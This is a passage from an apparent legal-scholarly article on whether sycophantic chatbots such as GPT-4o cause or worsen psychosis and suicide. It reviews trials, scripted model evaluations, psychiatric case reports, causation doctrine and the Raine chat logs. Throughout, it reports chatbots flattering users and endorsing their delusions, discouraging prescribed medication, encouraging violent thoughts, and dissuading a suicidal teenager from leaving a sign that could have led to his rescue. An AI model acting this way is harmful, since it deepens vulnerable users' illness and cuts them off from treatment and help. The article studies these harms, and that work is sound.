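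That comparison could reflect the harm of agreement, the benefit of disagreement, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. So part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the pushback in their comparison group. In a design defect case, the measured harm could likewise depend on whether the proposed safer chatbot would challenge the user or only stop agreeing.

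The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o, the model at issue in the ChatGPT cases. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal problems, such as neglecting sleep, in which uncritical support might be harmful.

At the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56 percent of the time. The sycophantic version did not reduce the time people spent with others, and its effect on emotional well-being did not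 differ from that of the other chatbots. The researchers erased the chat history after each conversation, so the trial did not test whether ChatGPT's memory adds to these effects.

Two other experiments measured mistaken beliefs more directly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), more of novices' wrong beliefs became neutral or correct when they used a less sycophantic chatbot. But a delusion persists despite strong evidence against it, unlike a wrong guess about a puzzle, which people readily give up.

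*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a mistaken belief might grow more extreme. In its simulations, even users who reason perfectly from the evidence can become certain of something false when a chatbot keeps telling them what they want to hear. Simulated users who know about sycophancy do so much less often but are not immune, which suggests that a warning would help some people. The word "cause" in the title refers to an effect on simulated users, not patients.

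Harm also usually requires a person to act on a belief. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In another experiment, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. These results make it plausible that a chatbot can influence what people do, but the experiments concerned ordinary decisions.

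### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers can ethically enroll people who are already ill if they expect the chatbot to help. New Atlas reports on a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, in people with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. The control group waited for access. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots respond to delusions, notes that Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.

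A company can cite this trial as evidence that chatbots help people. The trial also supports part of the plaintiffs' theory, because it suggests that talking with a chatbot can change the symptoms of a psychiatric illness, although it does not show that a chatbot can make them worse. Some of the improvement may have come from the expectation of help, since the control group had no chatbot.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students who texted another student became less lonely, while a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did.

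### Why trials cannot test for psychosis or suicide

Researchers cannot ethically give people a chatbot to see whether it causes psychosis or suicide. They are also unlikely to discover such an effect by accident. At the world suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, a four-week trial with 2,028 participants has about a 1.4 percent chance of a suicide. Even if the chatbot tripled the risk, the trial would have about a 96 percent chance of ending without one.

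Researchers could more easily justify a trial of a safer chatbot. Many people at risk already use ordinary chatbots, so a company could randomly give some of them a version that challenges delusions sooner and then compare the two groups' hospital admissions. Fewer admissions with the safer version would be strong evidence that the ordinary version does harm that a different design avoids. The trial would have to be large, and a company that already had good evidence for the safer version would find it hard to justify withholding it from the control group.

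### Tests with scripted and replayed conversations

Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 messages each and sent them to eight models. In each conversation, a lonely or curious user develops a delusion and finally asks for help acting on it. Half of the conversations state the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and half disguise them as innocent requests. Another AI model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it continued without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated.

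The average score was 0.91, and in 51 of the 128 conversations the chatbot never suggested seeking help. Replies to the disguised scripts were worse, averaging 1.07 against 0.76 for the open ones. In one conversation, a user planned to withdraw from relatives who had found the chats, and the chatbot called this "a brilliant and healthy strategy." A noncommittal reply counts as 1, so the overall average does not show that the chatbots usually agreed with delusions, though Au Yeung and colleagues interpret it as a strong tendency to perpetuate them.

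In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 scripted messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from an isolated, sleepless user who grows suspicious of technology. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a mental health problem. Two versions of GPT-5.1 began to do so on days 7 and 14 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Three Claude 4.5 models began to do so by day 6 and advised a break on most days.

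*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. The models replied to the same messages, and an AI judge checked the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion. Every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed less delusion-linked behavior than the original replies, but all still showed some harmful behaviors. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent, so short tests may understate the hazard of long conversations.

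The table compares models that appeared in at least two of the tests.

| Model | Au Yeung and colleagues: average delusion score (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Sterna and colleagues: first day the model raised a mental health concern | Moore and colleagues: delusion-linked behavior in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | Never | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | Day 22 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | Never | 64.1% |
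| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | Never | Not reported |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of all the models in the 12-message test and was among the worst in the 30-day test. A judge who asks about a method's error rate would want an explanation. The model may detect an obvious delusion but miss a slow decline. The difference may also be due to chance, because Sterna and colleagues ran the script only once per model and do not generalize beyond those conversations. Automated scoring adds further error, since the automated scorer used by Moore and colleagues matched human ratings only about 78 percent of the time.

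In all three tests, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the imaginary user got worse whatever the chatbot wrote. The tests therefore cannot show that a bad reply harmed anyone or that a good one would have helped.

The fixed messages help show whether a safer design was feasible, since every model faces the same user. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behavior in only 15.6 percent of replies, but it did not exist when the plaintiffs were using GPT-4o in 2025. GPT-4 Turbo was available then, and its rate was 32.3 percent, well below GPT-4o's. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 Turbo was not safer overall, because it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 percent in the original chats. Plaintiffs could also propose a new safeguard instead of an older model. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested one that scored the delusional language in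 a conversation as it unfolded and adjusted the chatbot's replies to the score, which substantially weakened the escalation.

### Model updates as natural experiments

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Both changes are natural experiments because they altered users' exposure at times the users did not choose. If delusional messages or hospital admissions rose with the update and fell after its withdrawal, users' existing illnesses could not easily explain the pattern.

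The April update was too brief for a simple count of deaths to be useful. If 500 million people used ChatGPT that week, about 865 of them would die by suicide at the world rate even without the update, and chance could easily move that number by nearly 60 in either direction. If the update tripled the risk for 500,000 vulnerable users whose normal rate was 100 per 100,000 a year, it would add about 19 deaths. Delusional messages are common enough to study over a few days, but hospital admissions would require months of follow-up, since a person whose delusion began that week might not reach a hospital until summer.

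To use the update as evidence, researchers would need to know when each account received and lost it. They would also need data on similar users whose model did not change over the same days, because a news story or a holiday could affect everyone at once. The best comparison would come from a gradual release in which the company chose at random who got the update first. If OpenAI kept records of such a release, plaintiffs could ask for them in discovery.

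GPT-4o's retirement lasted longer but is harder to interpret, because the replacement models differed from it in many ways besides sycophancy and some users may have moved to another company's chatbot. Losing a chatbot can itself be upsetting. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A rise in distress after the retirement would therefore not prove that GPT-4o had been protecting its users. Researchers would have to follow the same people long enough to separate a brief reaction to the loss from a lasting change in health.

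Lawyers would also need the exact version of the chatbot that each plaintiff used. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the harmful chats, delusion-linked behavior fell from 86.2 percent in the original replies to 50.3 percent in the new ones. They expected some drop because they had chosen excerpts that contained harmful replies. But the original chatbot may also have had hidden instructions, memories of other conversations or a slightly different model. Unless OpenAI preserved all of these, no later test can fully reproduce what a user saw.

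### From reinforcing delusions to causing psychosis

Suppose an expert testifies that GPT-4o reinforces delusions in tests and can therefore cause psychosis. A judge could exclude that opinion under *Joiner*, because the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. Even the mice in *Joiner* developed tumors, whereas these tests use simulated users, which cannot develop an illness.

The expert could narrow the gap by combining the tests with the trials. Tests and real chats indicate that GPT-4o often endorsed delusional statements, and trials show that agreement can make ordinary people surer of themselves. But this evidence does not support the claim that the effect can grow into a psychotic disorder in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. A shift of one point on a 7-point scale, in people discussing a quarrel, is weak evidence for that. Sycophancy could still be a plausible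 mechanism if other evidence established the effect. In the Neurontin litigation, a disputed mechanism reached the jury partly because pooled trials had already found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among people taking similar drugs. Chatbot plaintiffs have evidence of a mechanism but no comparable finding of increased psychosis or suicide.

An opinion that a chatbot aggravated a delusion requires less inference from the sycophancy trials than an opinion that it caused one, since the user already held the belief that the chatbot endorsed. But a man who is already certain that his neighbors are spying on him cannot become much more certain. A chatbot would more likely harm him by adding details to the delusion, keeping him from treatment or encouraging him to act. The trials did not measure those effects in people with delusions, so an expert would need evidence from patients to show that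 they occur.

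## Case reports and the dispute over causing or worsening illness

In 2025, psychiatrists began to publish case reports of psychosis in chatbot users, each describing one patient's history, symptoms, treatment and recovery. A case report can show exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone who was becoming ill, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether that person would have become ill anyway. Psychiatrists therefore disagree about whether chatbots create psychosis, set it off in people prone to it, or merely give it new subject matter.

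### A woman who tried to reach her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first reports, describes a patient, Ms. A, who was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant and had never been psychotic or manic.

After a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call, Ms. A began using GPT-4o. She asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy." ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck.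 You're at the edge of something."

Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could talk to her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three more days in the hospital.

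A plaintiff's lawyer might compare this relapse to the rechallenge evidence in the drug cases. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, summarizes the case as a relapse after the patient stopped her antipsychotic and resumed using the chatbot. But she had also restarted a stimulant and lost sleep, so the relapse does not isolate the chatbot's effect. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate," and her doctors thought the new delusions had arisen largely without its encouragement.

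Her first episode is better evidence. Pierre told Live Science in *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea of reaching her brother "only arose during the night of immersive chatbot use," and the chat log contains the replies that encouraged it. But she was grieving, had taken a stimulant and had missed two nights of sleep, so she might have developed some other delusion without a chatbot.

### Cases involving drugs, mood disorders and missed medication

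Drugs were the more likely cause in a case from England. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) described a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, slept about five hours over six nights, and talked at length with GPT-4o.

In the patient's transcript, the chatbot gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not quitting his job without a plan. But it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice. The doctors detained him and kept him away from ChatGPT, and he recovered over several weeks. Shah and Morrin call any contribution from the chatbot to his illness speculative.

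The refusal of treatment is easier to trace to the chatbot than the psychosis is. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar effect in a 19-year-old already diagnosed with psychosis. He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and over about three months he became less certain of his delusions. He also used the chatbot less during that time, so the case cannot show how much each change helped. But by encouraging a patient to skip medication, a chatbot could worsen an illness it did not cause, since psychosis often returns when patients stop treatment.

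*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes another case, in which a 13-year-old girl exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, sometimes for five hours a night. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then became manic, with a week of total insomnia and delusions of grandeur. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, a probable viral infection and relatives with mood disorders, and she had been consuming energy drinks. The mania cleared within three weeks of treatment, but she later became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would eventually have become manic without a chatbot, though she might not have become manic at 13.

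In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) report seeing a 41-year-old man with a history of psychosis brought on by cannabis and steroids. He was using cannabis and testosterone, working ever longer hours with AI and sleeping little when he came to believe that "unseen forces" were targeting him. Caldwell and Ho thought AI had probably worsened his symptoms by reducing his sleep, regardless of what it wrote.

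### Two larger collections

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that AI has harmed them. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and the rest came from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide.

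Plaintiffs may cite the finding that 45 percent of the reports seemed to describe a new mental illness and only 11 percent the worsening of an old one. In the Vanderbilt record search, by contrast, raters seldom thought a chatbot had made a previously healthy person ill. But the 45 percent figure is among the least reliable in its study. Agreement among that study's raters on the question was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis was reported for 55 percent of users who wrote for themselves, compared with 9 percent of those described by others. Some of the apparently new illnesses may therefore be old ones that the writer did not mention.

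Each side could also question the researchers' independence, because the head of the support group co-wrote the study and two other authors have research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what chatbots wrote. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm and used an AI model to label them. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. But the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group of healthy users. Chatbots might be just as sycophantic in ordinary conversations, so the 80 percent figure does not link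 sycophancy to delusions.

### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Suppose a man begins to suspect that his coworkers are watching him. A friend would probably express doubt, and a therapist would sympathize with his fear without confirming the belief. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with him, and he becomes more convinced.

The chatbot also mirrors the man, restating his suspicions in fluent prose that resembles his own and adding new details drawn from what he has said about his life. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adapted strongly to a user's first message, while users gradually adapted to the chatbot. Unlike a friend, who would eventually tire of the subject, the chatbot can keep elaborating for as long as he types.

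Memory lets the story continue across sessions. Without it, the man would have to explain his suspicions again each time, and a new conversation might begin with a more skeptical reply. OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations in April 2025, the same month as the sycophantic update. In the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, harm most often began between April and September of that year. Morrin and colleagues caution that growing use of chatbots could also explain this timing.

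As the man uses the chatbot more, he may withdraw from people who would contradict him. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that a chatbot can also disguise this isolation. People normally check their sense of reality against other people's independent views. A chatbot has no view of its own but feels like someone who does, so the man may believe that he still shares a sense of reality with others while his beliefs become more private.

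Finally, the man loses sleep. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that constant availability may disturb sleep, and disturbed sleep is a known risk factor for psychosis. After a bad night he is more suspicious and writes more alarming messages, and the chatbot again agrees with them.

Augustin and colleagues present their version of this spiral as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that the whole sequence causes psychosis. The steps also involve different defects. A man could lose sleep because the chatbot is always available, even if its replies are neutral, and his lost sleep would not support a claim about sycophancy.

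Lost sleep can be part of either side's explanation of a plaintiff's illness. Ms. A lost sleep first because of her job and then because she was using ChatGPT. A defense expert could list sleep loss as an alternative cause of her psychosis, but the sleep she lost while using ChatGPT would count as part of the chatbot's effect if she would otherwise have slept that night.

### What psychiatrists think the cases show

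Pierre and colleagues take the position most favorable to plaintiffs. They conclude that psychosis can emerge during immersive chatbot use in someone who has never been psychotic, and that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in Ms. A's first delusions. But they acknowledge that the chatbot's role might be "more coincidental than causal" if it merely reinforces existing beliefs. Pierre told PBS, in *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, that "AI-associated" psychosis means only that symptoms appear in the context of AI use. A lawyer who cites the case as proof that chatbots induce psychosis would be going beyond what that term means.

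Other researchers think chatbots act on an existing vulnerability. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat the chatbot as a new source of stress for people predisposed to psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with chatbot features such as sycophancy. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, people in the reported cases often had mood instability, insomnia or isolation, and some took stimulants or drugs for Parkinson's disease that affect dopamine.

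This position best fits the cases described here, but "vulnerability" can be very broad. Pierre and colleagues list possible risk factors that include recent stress, caffeine, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief. By that standard, much of the population is vulnerable, and a doctor who looks hard enough after a breakdown will nearly always find a risk factor. The disagreement over whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic therefore depends partly on who counts as healthy.

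Skeptics see a familiar illness with new content. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Nielsen and Osler give the example of James Tilly Matthews, who believed in 1810 that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler also object that the term "AI psychosis" lumps together different illnesses because all of them involve AI. But a chatbot, unlike the loom, responds to its user, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that this interactivity may change the risk.

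Nielsen and Osler also object to the word "induced." They argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, doctors might expect to see far more cases. This argument is weak, because a rare effect could easily go unnoticed among a billion users. Their stronger argument is that mental illness seldom has a single cause, and they compare the term "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis." But a plaintiff does not have to prove a single cause, so this objection does not defeat a legal claim.

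Some researchers make a related comparison to *folie à deux*, in which one person adopts another's delusions. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop of this kind between chatbots and users. Nielsen and Osler reply that the comparison is at best figurative, because a chatbot isn't psychotic and has no delusion to pass on.

Au Yeung and colleagues consider whether to recognize a distinct condition. In the reported cases, patients mostly have delusions and seldom have the hallucinations or disordered speech common in other psychotic illnesses. They withdraw from people but still socialize intensely with the chatbot. Recognizing a condition would give doctors a reason to ask about chatbots and give researchers a common definition. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and the label could lead people to reinterpret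 their experiences to fit what they have read about it. A court does not have to settle this debate, because a plaintiff with an existing diagnosis can still argue that a chatbot caused or worsened the illness.

### How courts treat case reports

American courts usually accept case reports as a reason to investigate a possible cause, but not as sufficient proof of general causation. *Glastetter v. Novartis*, a 2001 case, concerned a woman who had a stroke after taking a drug to stop lactation. A federal appeals court explained that case reports do little to rule out other causes. The judge in the Zoloft case *Miller* treated reports of suicidal patients similarly.

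Courts make exceptions when the patient's own history provides a comparison. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), a factory worker blamed airborne talc for his sinus disease. His symptoms improved when he stayed away from work and worsened when he returned. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favor even though his expert had no population studies. Chatbot cases rarely provide such a clear comparison. Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the patients may have had a form of psychosis that starts suddenly and clears within weeks. If so, recovery after a user gives up the chatbot is weak evidence of causation, because the illness might have ended then anyway.

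Case reports are also more persuasive when other research already explains most of the causal chain. Pierre and colleagues mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis, so that patient would mainly have to prove that the advice led him to take it. A plaintiff whom a chatbot persuaded to stop an antipsychotic could similarly rely on existing research.

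Case reports that cannot prove causation may still show that a company knew of a possible danger. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), investors accused a company of hiding reports that its cold remedy had destroyed users' sense of smell. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, holding that even reports that are not statistically significant can matter to investors. A chatbot plaintiff could make a similar argument in a failure-to-warn claim but would still have to prove causation.

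### Why the choice of position changes the legal question

The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases say that chatbots can both cause and worsen psychosis. These are separate claims of general causation. To prove that chatbots cause psychosis, an expert needs evidence about people who were well before they used one. To prove that chatbots worsen it, the expert needs evidence that people who are already ill do worse when a chatbot endorses their delusions than when it does not. The table shows how each position affects the proof and the damages.

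| What the chatbot did | What the plaintiff must show chatbots can do | What the damages may cover |
|---|---|---|
| Created the illness | Make people without a prior disorder psychotic | The whole illness |
| Triggered a vulnerability | Set off a first episode in predisposed people | The whole illness, less a discount if it would probably have come anyway |
| Worsened an existing illness | Make symptoms more severe or longer lasting, or interfere with treatment | The added harm |
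| Supplied only the content of a delusion | Lead people to harmful acts by changing what they believe | Harm from those acts, but not the illness |

The last row matters most in cases of violence. A man might have become paranoid even without a chatbot, but never have hurt anyone if the chatbot had not told him that his brother was a spy. The chatbot would then be a but-for cause of the attack but not of the paranoia.

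The published cases make it easier to argue that a chatbot worsened an illness than that it caused one, but a plaintiff must still prove the worsening. Psychotic illnesses improve and worsen on their own, so a relapse during heavy chatbot use may be a coincidence. An expert would have to explain why the relapse was worse or came sooner than expected from the patient's history.

### The vulnerable plaintiff

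Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that a healthier person would have been unharmed. California's standard jury instructions apply the rule to anyone unusually susceptible to injury.

The rule also covers mental illness. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a car collision that left nobody physically injured. The jury found for the defendants, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not let jurors properly consider whether the collision had triggered an illness she was already prone to. The appeals court also said that her damages might be lower if she would probably have become ill anyway.

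The same principle limits what a plaintiff can recover for aggravation. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder usually needs one hospital stay every two years, but needs three in a single year after a chatbot persuades him to stop his medication. The company would owe him for the extra stays and the suffering that came with them, but not for the disorder. In a wrongful death case, the death is the added harm if the person would otherwise have lived, however ill he was before.

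The vulnerable-plaintiff rule only determines how much a defendant must pay, so a plaintiff still has to prove that the chatbot was defective or the company careless. In allergy cases, for example, courts commonly require a manufacturer to warn of a reaction only if a substantial number of people are susceptible to it. A chatbot company could argue that a user's reaction was too unusual to require a warning. That argument is harder to make about psychosis and bipolar disorder, which affect millions of people.

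Courts disagree about what to do when jurors cannot separate the old harm from the new. Some make the defendant pay for the entire condition, while others require the plaintiff to prove how much of it the defendant caused. This difference could decide the outcome for someone in a first episode of psychosis, who has no earlier episodes to compare it with. Experts would have to use research on other patients to estimate how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

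## Chat logs and medical history as proof in one person's case

*Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains the problem of specific causation with an example loosely based on a real lawsuit. A woman takes the cholesterol drug Lipitor for several years and then develops type 2 diabetes. Studies might show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, but she also has a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and she has reached an age when the disease becomes more common. A family suing over a suicide faces the same problem, often with a longer list of possible causes.

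### Differential etiology step by step

Medical experts usually assess specific causation using differential etiology. The method has four steps when applied to a man who became delusional while using a chatbot.

1. The expert confirms the diagnosis. Mania, schizophrenia and drug reactions can all produce delusions, but they have different causes.
2. The expert rules in every plausible cause, such as stimulants, lost sleep, bipolar disorder and the chatbot's replies.
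3. The expert rules out causes that do not fit the man's history. A clean drug test on the day he fell ill would count against stimulants.
4. The expert justifies what remains by explaining why the evidence points to it, not just by noting that nothing else is left.

Courts often call this method, differential etiology, "differential diagnosis", but diagnosis identifies a patient's disease, while etiology concerns its cause. A psychiatrist who is good at telling mania from schizophrenia may have no special skill at working out why a patient developed either. Sanders and colleagues note that lawyers, not scientists, invented differential etiology. They also think judges too often treat it as logical deduction, when it requires statistical reasoning and an account of how the causes relate to one another.

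An expert should list only things that can cause the harm, so ruling in depends on general causation. Suppose an expert listed the man's wireless router, eliminated everything else and concluded that the router had made him psychotic. Even if each elimination were correct, the conclusion would be worthless without evidence that routers can cause psychosis. In *Reference Manual*, a blog post about the judges' handbook of that name, Schachtman approves of the handbook's third edition for recognizing that the method presupposes general causation. If the only reliable evidence is that chatbots worsen psychosis, an expert may list the chatbot as a cause of a relapse but not as the origin of the illness.

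Ruling out alternative causes works best when only one possible cause produced the harm, as when either a virus or a drug damaged a patient's liver. It works less well for suicide, which can have several but-for causes. If an expert cannot rule out depression, the chatbot may still be a cause, but the expert has to explain how the causes acted together and whether the person would have died without the chatbot's contribution.

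Judges disagree about how to treat unknown causes. In *Tamraz v. Lincoln Electric* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict for a welder with Parkinson's disease. Most cases of Parkinson's have no known cause, so ruling out the known ones did little to show that welding fumes were responsible. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), where it let experts attribute a rare lymphoma to drugs even though many cases have no known cause. California's appeals court took a similar view in the 2015 Actos case, holding that an expert need not rule out other causes that lack substantial evidence.

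Doctors often cannot identify what set off a first episode of psychosis, so even a plaintiff with no earlier illness or history of drug use needs evidence linking the episode to the chatbot, such as a delusion that began with one of its suggestions.

### The psychological autopsy

When the user has died, an expert can attempt a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs the user's state of mind from interviews with relatives and friends and from medical, school and police records. Edwin Shneidman and his colleagues in Los Angeles developed the method in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unexplained deaths were suicides or accidents. In a chatbot suit, both sides usually agree that the death was a suicide but disagree about why it happened, which is harder to establish.

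The method is more reliable for some questions than for others. Relatives can often describe months of sleeplessness or withdrawal well enough for a psychiatrist to recognize depression, although critics doubt that they can accurately report another person's inner symptoms. Relatives also know the outcome, which can change what they remember and which events seem important, and they may be plaintiffs in the lawsuit.

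The investigation of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa shows how badly such a reconstruction can go wrong. The FBI analyzed the personality of Clayton Hartwig, one of the 47 sailors killed, and concluded that he had caused the explosion deliberately. Most of the psychologists who reviewed the analysis for Congress found it unsound. Later tests suggested that the explosion might have been an accident, and the Navy apologized to Hartwig's family.

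Courts have allowed experts to testify about what contributed to a suicide. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court let a psychiatrist testify that a mother's treatment of her teenage daughter, whom she had pushed into nude dancing, contributed to the girl's suicide. An expert in a chatbot case would have to go further and say whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. Nobody can check that answer, so the expert's method has no known error rate for the central question in the case.

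### What chat logs add

Chat logs make this reconstruction less dependent on memory, because the user wrote the messages before anyone knew the outcome. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam Raine's parents in October 2025, draws on his conversations with ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on April 11, 2025. Its claims are allegations, but they illustrate what a log can contain.

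Chat logs can establish the dose, meaning how much a person used the chatbot. Adam's use, for example, rose from less than an hour a day in December to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March.

Adam was in distress before he became a very heavy user. In late fall he wrote about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died, and in December he wrote that the possibility of suicide was calming. In *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects companies to argue first that heavy use was a symptom of an independent illness. Adam's early messages give that argument some support, but the chatbot's later replies could still have made his condition worse.

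The wording of a reply can connect it to a particular decision. In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If that reply changed his mind, it removed a chance of rescue. This exchange is better evidence of causation than months of general flattery, because a jury can consider what would probably have happened if he had left the sign.

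A chat log also records the user's own explanations. Shortly before his death, Adam wrote that there was "something chemically wrong with my brain" and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can use these statements because California's evidence code lets a defendant in a wrongful death suit offer the dead person's words against the relatives who are suing. But Adam was explaining that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, so he had a reason to name his brain as the cause.

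### The competing accounts in Raine

OpenAI uses the same conversations to argue that ChatGPT was not to blame for Adam's death. Its lawyers point to his earlier suicidal thoughts and say that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. The table compares these claims with the family's figures.

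| Evidence | Cited by | What it could help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Adam | Family | He told ChatGPT about his thoughts | Whether the replies made them worse |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | Family | Suicide became a regular subject of its replies | Whether the replies encouraged or discouraged it |
| 377 of Adam's messages flagged for self-harm | Family | OpenAI's software could have triggered a safeguard | Whether the safeguard would have saved him |
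| Flagged messages rising from 2 or 3 a week to more than 20 | Family | He got worse while using ChatGPT | Whether ChatGPT was the reason |
| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI | ChatGPT often gave safe advice | Whether its other replies undid that advice |
| Suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT | OpenAI | ChatGPT did not create them | Whether he would otherwise have died in April 2025 |

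The family's lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This ratio means little, because ChatGPT's replies were often much longer than his messages and the count includes referrals to suicide hotlines. Counting how many replies discouraged suicide, encouraged it or gave practical help would be far more informative.

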